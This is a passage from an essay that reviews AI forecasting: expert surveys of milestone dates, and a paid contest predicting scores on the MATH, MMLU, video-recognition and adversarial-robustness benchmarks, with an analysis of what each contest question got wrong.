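| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | By 2033 | Disputed | Pluribus, 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video | 2022 | By 2033 | Disputed | AlphaStar, 2019 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | By 2033 | Met | Agent57, 2020 |
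| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | By 2033 | Met | DeepSeek, 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed | Disagreement over an AI paper in a top journal |

The dates for the 2016 survey are 2016 plus the medians in Grace and colleagues' appendix. This puts Angry Birds in 2019, a year earlier than the date Alexander graded.

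Some forecasts were too early and others too late. Researchers in 2016 expected a program to win at Angry Birds within three years, but it took more than nine, perhaps only because rich laboratories put little effort into it. They expected the Putnam competition to take about 34 years, and it took nine.

These eight tasks aren't a random sample of the list, because tasks associated with a famous program are the easiest to grade. Counting the hits and misses among them therefore wouldn't fairly measure how accurate the researchers were.

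Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks in the repeated surveys, whether or not they thought somebody had already done them. A gamma distribution covers only the time after the survey, so the group's median date for Atari in 2023 had to be in the future, even though Agent57 had appeared three years earlier. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 forecasts, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Moving the date later was reasonable for some tasks, such as Angry Birds. For others, the respondents may not have heard that the task had been done, or may have read the wording more strictly than the people who claimed success.

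### The form of the question

The surveys also asked about two broader events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, respondents were to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption.

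| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or very nearly. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random and had 1,714 answers to one and 774 to the other, so differences between the groups can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

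Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about HLMI and labour differ. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about labour had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work or, despite the instructions, about when employers would actually replace people.

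A smaller change of wording, asking for probabilities instead of years, also has a large effect. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Alexander noticed the same inconsistency in the 2016 forecasts for classifying images. Adamczewski's figures for individual answers show the effect without any curve-fitting. When people were asked how many years away a 50% chance was, the median answer was 20, but when they were asked for the probability within 40 years, the median answer was still only 50%.

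The difference goes the same way in all three surveys, on both narrow and broad tasks. One possible reason is that people treat the numbers in a question as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are sensible dates and spread their probability across them. (The first survey used 40 by mistake where its other questions used 50, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.) Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the answers of two groups whose estimates of how long it will take differ by a factor of two.

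Adamczewski would go further and combine the answers about tasks and occupations, because he considers them two versions of one question. His preferred methods give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is partly concerned with how people cite the results. Among 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both. A combined figure would stop people from choosing the answer they like. However, 2073 is far from what either group said, and giving tasks more weight than occupations would change it. Publishing both dates together makes it clearer that the researchers have no stable view.

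The forecast also depends on where the respondents studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Citations and years of experience made little difference in either survey.

### Do the narrow dates add up to the broad one?

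A forecaster could work out a date for HLMI by listing the tasks that machines can't yet do, estimating a date for each and taking the latest. If the respondents did something like this, their forecasts for individual tasks and for HLMI should change together.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates for the 32 shared tasks moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about the broad question without changing their views much about its parts.

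This isn't conclusive, because HLMI depends on the last task, not the average one. Suppose 99 of 100 tasks will be feasible by 2030 and the last by 2060. If the date for the last one moves to 2047, HLMI comes 13 years sooner but the average task only 0.13 years sooner. People expected most of the listed tasks within ten years, so those tasks may have little to do with the date of HLMI.

It is also unfair to compare changes in near and distant dates by the number of years they moved. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were about 14 months apart, so a task whose date moved one year earlier was about 2.2 years closer in the second survey. If it was eight years away in 2022, the expected wait fell by just over a quarter. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by a similar proportion, about a third, from 37 years to 24.

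The hardest tasks on the list give a better test, since they should matter most for HLMI. The appendix to the preprint compares the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who were asked for years, after removing the most extreme answers. The answers for HLMI fell by 12.5 years, while those for writing a bestseller fell by only six. The answers for proving publishable theorems, which had the most distant date of any task in the 2016 survey, hardly changed, with a 95% confidence interval of about seven years in either direction. The answers for discovering the laws of a virtual world rose by 3.5 years.

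Forecasts for occupations changed more than those for tasks. The answers about when AI researchers' work would be automated fell by 22 years, and those for the last occupation to be automated fell by 32. So views about distant, broadly defined events changed much more than views about difficult, concrete ones.

The published dates also can't all belong to one coherent forecast. In 2016, respondents as a group put HLMI 45 years away, but they put automation of the job of AI researcher between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. Anyone who had worked out the HLMI date from dates for particular tasks and jobs could not have expected machines to do every task before they could do that job. Different people answered the questions about HLMI and occupations, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves.

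However, Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level, not far from the 24 years for HLMI. Perhaps researchers think about their own field and assume that the others will take about as long. If so, they base the HLMI date on something they know, though not on the list of tasks, and the date would be too early if any field lags behind.

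The most likely explanation is that people answer the broad question from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and could have changed that impression without providing much information about theorem-proving. The 2047 date is therefore probably not a conclusion drawn from the narrower forecasts, and checking those forecasts wouldn't necessarily show whether it is right.

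### A survey about achievement

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked about some of the same tasks in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022). They asked when somebody would have achieved each task and made the result public, whereas AI Impacts had asked when each task would be feasible.

For several tasks, the dates were earlier in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 survey, even though asking about achievement instead of feasibility should have made them later, since a task can't be achieved before it is feasible. The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. They were also more optimistic about assembling any LEGO set and composing a hit song. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language models may explain the change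 for the bestseller.

Zhang and colleagues' date of 2059 is ten years later than the 2049 that Grace and colleagues had published for the same task in the same 2016 survey. The difference probably comes from the method, because Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers, as AI Impacts does, but then take the median shape and the median scale and draw one curve from those. With Ann, Ben and Carol, this would give Ben's curve. They chose the method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. They also warn that a gamma distribution assumes the event will happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe.

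For the broad question, Zhang and colleagues used an easier definition than HLMI, requiring machines only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was still 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that their method gives for HLMI in the 2016 survey. Either researchers had come to expect slower progress in those three years, or the definition made little difference to their answers.

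They could partly separate these explanations because they had also written to the people who took the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group got the original HLMI definition both times. Its 50% date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, but with only 49 people the change wasn't statistically significant.

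## Vision: video recognition and resistance to altered images

A forecasting contest that opened in August 2021 asked people to predict scores instead of dates and paid them for accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid its 2023 respondents the same amount whatever they predicted. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group commissioned the contest from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prizes.

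### The contest

Forecasters predicted what the state of the art on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. The other two test how well vision systems recognise actions in short videos and images altered to fool them.

Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, weighted toward the later years. Across all six questions, including two about computing power, the contest offered $3,000 for 2022, rising to $12,000 for 2025. If the questions shared the 2022 money equally, each had $500 to divide among 60 to 70 people, or about $8 per person, which was too little to motivate a week of research.

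Platforms like Hypermind typically pay according to a proper scoring rule. Entrants gave a full forecast distribution for each date, but on some questions Hypermind's interface capped the standard deviation, which measures the distribution's spread. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained that the caps made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been.

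A cap can make an ordinary miss look like a bad one. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 70.4%, give or take a standard deviation of 4 points, but can only enter 2 points. If the score turns out to be 66.6%, the bell curve she believed in gave a 17% chance of a result that low, while the one she entered gave only 3%. (The standard deviations are invented, but the scores are real.)

### Recognising an action

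The video benchmark, Something Something v2, is named after its labels, which use "something" in place of the object's name. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) lists labels such as "Pulling something from left to right", "Throwing something" and "Pretending to throw something". Recognising a cup in the video barely helps a system choose the right label. The system has to follow what the hand does to the cup from frame to frame, including whether the cup actually leaves the hand.

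The dataset has 174 labels, so random guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time. According to *PKS^4* (2026), it contains 168,913 videos for training, 24,777 for validation (checking a system during development) and 27,157 for testing. Systems are usually scored by the share of videos for which their first choice is the correct label. Earlier systems that *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) uses for comparison scored between 62.5% and 69.6%.

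### Recognising an altered picture

CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. The best systems classify almost all of them correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a system still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one.

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The attacker may raise or lower every number in the image by at most 8, a limit researchers write as 8/255. The result usually looks to a person like a slightly noisy version of the same picture.

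In a common attack, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers in the picture would increase the network's error. The attacker then moves every number slightly in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. The standard defence, adversarial training, runs this attack during training and teaches the network to classify the altered pictures correctly. In symbols, the trainer looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average of max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*), where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the error, and the maximum is taken over all permitted changes δ.

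Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, and researchers often tested their own defences with weak ones. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A network gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Their instructions include a small demonstration with 50 pictures. The network classifies 46 correctly before any attack, or 92%. The first attack in a low-compute version of AutoAttack fools it on 19 of those, which leaves 27, or 54%. The second attack fools it on one more, for a final score of 52%. A simpler attack on the same network gave 58%. A question about "robust accuracy" that didn't name the attack could resolve differently depending on which one the tester used. Small departures from the standard procedure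 can also change the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test pictures and left out one of the four attacks, and its scores were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences can enter. For example, a network must always classify the same picture the same way, because randomness often makes the attacker's calculations harder without making the network more robust. They invite people to design attacks tailored to particular networks, and they want the leaderboard to show the best known robust accuracy for each one. A network's score can fall after publication if somebody finds a better attack, so the resolution criteria should specify when to read the leaderboard.

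### Forecasts and results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Both results fell towards the edges of the crowd's distributions. The crowd did much worse on the two language benchmarks, where the results were outside its 90% intervals. Lifland had predicted slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks, which could have helped him only on robustness. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* he reports finishing 70th out of 146 in that year's round.

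Croce and colleagues' list from early 2022 still ranked a network from March 2021 first for robustness, with 66.56% (rounded to 66.6% in the table). The forecasters had expected a gain of nearly four points, but there was none.

Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly while safety improved slowly. One benchmark over ten months is weak evidence for that, especially when a single paper can raise the record by several points.

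### What a forecaster could have seen

| Date of paper | Robust accuracy | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 59.53% | Extra photographs without labels |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | A larger network, among other changes |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Better ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2023 | 70.69%, then 71.07% | Better synthetic pictures, then a modified network |
| April 2024 | 74% | More computation and 300 million synthetic pictures |

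The first three rows were public when the contest opened. A straight line from the first to the third, extended to June 2022, gives about 71%, close to the crowd's forecast. Hypermind's question pages contained very little discussion, so it isn't clear whether the forecasters reasoned this way.

Progress was less even than the line suggests. In April 2020 the best network on the list was still at 60.04%, so a single paper from October 2020 accounts for most of the gain. That paper's smaller network, which had the same design as the 2019 network, reached 62.76%, so about half of the paper's improvement on the 2019 score came from using a much larger network. A forecast of another jump therefore had to consider whether anyone would pay for an even larger one.

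The record moves in jumps, and unless somebody breaks the leading defence, it either stays exactly where it is or rises. A sensible forecast in August 2021 would therefore have put a good deal of probability on 66.56% itself and spread the rest above it. Lifland says that Hypermind, unlike Metaculus, didn't let him combine several curves into one forecast, so he couldn't have entered a forecast with this shape.

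Lower-ranked entries were also improving. With a network of the same design but no extra photographs, researchers had gone from 57.14% in October 2020 to 64.20% in March 2021 by training on synthetic pictures, which another program generates. They reached 66.10% in October 2021, just after the contest stopped taking forecasts. This method produced the later records. A forecaster who noticed it could reasonably have expected 70% eventually, but would have been wrong to expect it by June 2022, since it came in 2023.

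### Why robustness is harder

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why such a simple problem remained unsolved. One reason is the amount of computation required. Running a ten-step attack on every training picture makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual, and robust networks also need to be larger and train on more pictures.

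To see what more spending would buy, they trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Here *L* is the network's error on a mix of ordinary and attacked pictures, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains however large they get. Better synthetic pictures lower *E*, though not to zero. According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect pictures.

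Matching human performance through more computing power alone is impractical. Their record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many, which would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that people no longer agreed with its original label. The human study was small, so the exact figure is uncertain. But 95% robust accuracy would be too strict a threshold for a forecasting question, in Terraform and Goldhaber's sense, because a system could reach it only by giving answers that people consider wrong.

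*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* had already criticised the 8/255 limit in 2021, for a different reason. It found that simple detectors could spot nearly all of AutoAttack's altered pictures at this limit, so such attacks would seldom succeed in practice. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of real-world security, but it doesn't make the score easier to forecast or raise. An attacker who knew about the detector might look for changes that fool it too.

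Video systems could build on progress in general-purpose vision. In a table in *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026), an older system that started from a network trained on labelled pictures and videos scored 65.9% on Something Something v2. A newer one that started from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 73.0%. The designs also differ, so the starting point may not explain the whole gain. Still, video researchers in 2021 could expect to benefit from the large sums companies were spending on general-purpose vision. That spending helped robustness much less, because robustness needed its own expensive training.

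Robust networks are also usually less accurate in ordinary use. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues' instructions include a test on pictures of heavy fog, in which an ordinary network got 74.4% right and three robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%, although robust training does help with such corruptions on average. A company that doesn't expect attacks therefore has little reason to pay more for a robust network.

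### When researchers stop competing

A score can stay flat because the problem is hard or because nobody is working on it. The second explanation was the trivial pathway in Terraform and Goldhaber's Angry Birds question.

The robustness score stayed flat in 2021 and 2022 despite researchers' interest in the problem. They had written more than 3,000 papers on attacks of this kind, and Croce and colleagues' list includes at least six papers from between October 2021 and February 2022. None of these beat the record, though some used small networks and probably weren't meant to.

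The record in 2026 is less clear. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranks the 2024 network first, so the state of the art was at least 74%. If its ranking was up to date, nobody had beaten that network in two years. *Auto-ART* (2026) even describes the 70.69% network from 2023 as state of the art. Authors would be more likely to know the current record if competition in the field were fierce.

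If a benchmark has merely been neglected, rather than being difficult, the first well-funded group to make a serious attempt should make a large gain. Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at a US national laboratory, found some waste in earlier methods and could match the old record with 20% less computation. Yet with a larger budget they gained only three points, which suggests that the benchmark is difficult. On the other hand, their estimates imply that training Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took up to 40 times as much computation as training their record network. Large companies could easily have afforded a bigger attempt, but judging by the formula, they had little reason to expect much from one.

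Recent papers don't make it easy to find the record for video. The highest score in the table from *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity* is 74.3%, a point below the result of June 2022. The table compares particular methods under particular conditions, so the lower score doesn't mean that video recognition got worse. Researchers often use an older benchmark this way once they have lost interest in who is first. *Forecasting AI Overview*, Steinhardt's list of his posts on the subject, has reviews of only the contest's first two years, and the second review covers only the language benchmarks.

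Much of the competition has moved to models that answer questions about videos in words. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests whether such models detect events that last only a moment. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, got 39.6% right, and GPT-5.4 got 20.4%. Someone who tracked only scores on Something Something v2 would miss both the progress and the weaknesses of these models.

Forecasting platforms then have to decide what to do with questions about the old benchmark, since these can stay open for years. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), for example, took forecasts from July 2022 to June 2025. If nobody publishes new results in the meantime, a question about the best published score resolves at an old number, even if a current system could easily beat it. For a question that runs for several years, it would be safer to name someone to test the leading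 systems on the closing date and to set aside money for the test.

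## Language models: exam and mathematics scores

The other half of Steinhardt's contest was about language models, whose progress forecasters greatly underestimated, although they had overestimated progress on robustness. Within a year of the contest's opening, researchers raised the record on a mathematics benchmark from 6.9% to 50.3%.

### The two benchmarks

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, including Steinhardt, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. A model has to produce the answer without options to choose from. It may write out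 its working, but a program marks only the final answer.

Six university students had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% and lost marks only through arithmetic errors. The language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and 6.9% was still the record when the contest opened in August 2021.

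*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, with many questions taken from practice exams. In one medical question, a man has low blood calcium after a surgeon removes his thyroid and ties off several blood vessels in his neck. The test-taker must pick which of four vessels the surgeon damaged. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. By August 2021 the best score on the benchmark's leaderboard was 53.9%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3.

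### The first year

| Benchmark | Record in August 2021 | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 53.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |

Both results fell far into the upper tails of the crowd's distributions. A 90% interval usually leaves 5% above its upper end, so a well-calibrated crowd should see a result that high about one time in twenty. Because a general improvement in language models raises both scores, two such results together are more likely than the 1 in 400 chance they would have if the benchmarks were independent.

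Some of the error came from Hypermind's limits on how wide forecasts could be. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that, without those limits, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He didn't use all the width he was allowed for MATH, and he thought the result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have entered a distribution of any shape.

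Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the highest MATH score as of 2026. They could enter any distribution, yet 50.3%, a score reached four years before that date, was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. So better pay and better software would probably not have made the forecast accurate.

Google researchers released the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The best published score before it was 6.9%, according to their paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). If they had released it a day later, the question would have resolved at about 6.9%, and the forecast would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

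The paper's release date determined that answer, but the forecasters underestimated progress whether it came out in June or July. They had predicted scores of 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. By the summer of 2022, a language model had almost reached the score they expected for 2025.

### How the MATH record rose

Google's model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained it further on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which programs for collecting web text often delete. This training raised the score to 33.6%. Having Minerva write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer raised it to 50.3%.

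Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few ways to get it right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and each of ten different wrong answers in 7%. In 64 attempts, the correct answer will come up about 19 times and each wrong answer four or five times, so the vote will nearly always be right. The vote would fail if the model gave the same wrong answer in half of its attempts.

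Hendrycks and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, if the trend with model size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Minerva passed 40% with about 2 × 10²³ times fewer parameters. They were right that larger models alone wouldn't be enough (PaLM scored 8.8%), and they had called for new methods. But they had also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering, so one of the methods Minerva relied on looked like a dead end in 2021. That evidence came from a few tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and it was a poor guide to how a better-trained model would do with the same method.

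### Forecasts for June 2023

In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025. After Minerva, he decided to make his own forecasts. He and his research group spent an hour on them in July 2022, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

For MATH, he first extrapolated the trend. The record had risen by nearly three points a month since the benchmark appeared, which would give about 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of the old rate, which gave 71%. He also added up the gains he expected from possible improvements to Minerva, and the middle of that estimate was 71% as well.

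He then estimated the chance of no significant progress. Important papers on language models had been coming out at about 1.7 a year, and he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for large projects on mathematics. If both appear at random at those rates, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%, for the papers and e^(−1.1), or 33%, for the projects. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of a year with neither. But a year without one would probably also be a year without the other, and the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH, so he put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%. He raised his median slightly, to 73%, because Metaculus' forecasters were at 74%. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and another 10% to a score above 90%.

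For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that the best models were good at different subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5% but scored only 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. A model with Minerva's score on those subjects and Chinchilla's on the rest would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and reach 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, less than a lab could expect from combining the two models' strengths, while Steinhardt forecast 82%.

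| Benchmark | Hypermind median | Steinhardt median | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Result, 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | Close to Steinhardt's | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, as he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Both are near the middle, though he admits that two results are a small sample. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. (He also compared forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023.)

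Hypermind came last in Steinhardt's ranking. It did well on MATH, where the result fell within its fairly narrow forecast distribution, but the MMLU result was far outside its range for the second year running. Its forecasters also had the advantage that they could revise their answers until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt made his forecasts and said publicly that their MMLU median looked too low.

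One commenter who had taken part thought Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed than others. The site also displayed the current record, which may have kept careless forecasters' predictions close to it. Another commenter wondered whether the average included forecasts from the previous year that nobody had updated.

The first commenter stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. For part of the year, everyone else was trying to predict a number that some people already knew.

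Metaculus let people keep forecasting, but the extra months helped with only one of the benchmarks. On *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the final median was 86.6%, almost exactly right, but GPT-4's score had been public since March. On MATH, the final median was 76.3%, which was further from the answer than the median in July 2022, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%.

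### Steinhardt's list of improvements

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) reported the 69.6% on MATH, using a fine-tuned GPT-4. Steinhardt had published a list of possible improvements with his forecast, so he could check his reasons as well as the total. The table compares that list with his later estimate of what each item contributed.

| Source of improvement | Points expected in July 2022 | Points estimated in 2023 |
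|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among solutions | 8 easily, up to 25 | 0 (the method was ineligible) |
| Further training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

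The last column adds up to 18 points, although the record actually rose by 19.3.

He had forgotten that developers usually train a larger model on more text as well, which helps independently of size. He had also assumed that each new system would keep the advantages of the one before. GPT-4 was probably better than PaLM in general, but Lightman and colleagues trained it on only 1.5 billion extra tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He now reminds himself that a new system can be worse than an old one in some respects.

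The largest gain came from better step-by-step reasoning, which Steinhardt had expected, though he thought it would probably come from improvements in how people prompted a finished model. Lightman and colleagues instead had the model solve practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those. They only wanted to teach it to write one step per line, but Steinhardt thinks the training also made it better at mathematics, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on a set of easier school problems from 74% to 82%.

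All of these estimates are guesses, because OpenAI hadn't published enough about GPT-4's training for outsiders to separate the effects. Steinhardt also worked out the figures for 2023 partly with the same rules of thumb he had used for the forecast. The comparison is good evidence that he named most of the right causes, but weak evidence that he knew how much each would matter. His total was close partly because his mistakes cancelled out. He underestimated the gains from the larger model and predicted none from the extra data, but he also included gains from a better way of choosing solutions, none of which counted toward the actual score.

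Steinhardt had expected most of the progress on MMLU to come from larger, better-trained general models, and it did. GPT-4 scored 86.4% without fine-tuning for the test. He had also expected improvements in step-by-step prompting. People had publicly described ways to raise the score with such prompting, but nobody had written up a formal result for MMLU, so none could count.

### How the rules changed the answers

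The resolution criteria for MATH let a model write out its working and train on anything except the test problems. Only scores reported in a paper or through a lab's official channels counted. Steinhardt would settle doubtful cases, although he acknowledged it was "a bit sketchy" to judge a question he was also forecasting.

The ban on training with test problems lowered the result for 2023 by about ten points. MATH has 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. To get more training data, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and tested their models on the remaining 500. They used the data to train a second model, which checked each step of a solution and picked the best of many attempts. This beat voting by about ten points. The score was a fair measure of ability because they had not trained on those 500 problems, but using the other 4,500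 broke the rule. If the score had counted, the question would have resolved near 80%, in the upper half of Steinhardt's distribution.

Using only 500 problems also made the score less precise. The choice of problems gives the 69.6% score a margin of error of about four points either way. That range spans roughly the 32nd to the 52nd percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so his figure of the 41st percentile is only approximate.

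People argued most about the use of calculators. In August 2023, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* reported a score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Ordinary GPT-4 had scored 42.2%, and the ability to run code raised this to 69.7%. The rest of the gain came from telling the model to check its answers with code, and from a vote among many solutions that gave more weight to those it had verified. The result came too late for the June 2023 question, but it mattered for the 2024 one.

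When someone mentioned it under Steinhardt's post, a commenter who had helped collect the students' scores replied that it didn't count. The students had worked without calculators, which the contests ban. Code also makes some problems far easier. On many questions from one of the contests, a short program can try 1,000 possible answers. The commenter pointed out that someone had stated the rule in early 2022, but this was in a comment under an older question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Another reader found nothing in the newer question's text that excluded code.

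Steinhardt doesn't seem to have assumed a ban either. In his July 2022 forecast, he listed calculators among the ways to beat Minerva and gave a 50% chance that someone would try one if an industrial lab published a paper focused on mathematics.

Other commenters thought code should count whatever the rules were. They argued that an AI system in ordinary use can run code, and that a calculator program runs on the same hardware as the model. The reply was that a human brain also computes, yet everyone understands that "no calculators" doesn't forbid mental arithmetic. Counting code probably makes sense for measuring what a deployed system can do, but not for comparing models with the students. Question writers needed to choose between these purposes in advance and state the choice in the resolution criteria. The wording of one bet did make this clear, by requiring a score above 90% without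 a calculator.

MMLU had a simpler rule that models must not have trained specifically on its questions, and the leaderboard would settle doubtful cases. But the answer to a question about the highest reported score also depends on how each developer runs the test. Mai and Liang (2024) complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often ran it inconsistently, which made their scores hard to compare. They retested models with the same simple prompts and published all of the models' answers.

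### The end of both benchmarks

Barnett's question about the best MATH score before 2025 resolved at 94.8%. Hypermind's original forecast for June 2025 was 52%, with an interval from about 40% to 60%, so researchers beat it by 43 percentage points six months early. Metaculus' forecasters had seen Minerva when they gave a median of 88% for June 2025, which was also too low, but by much less.

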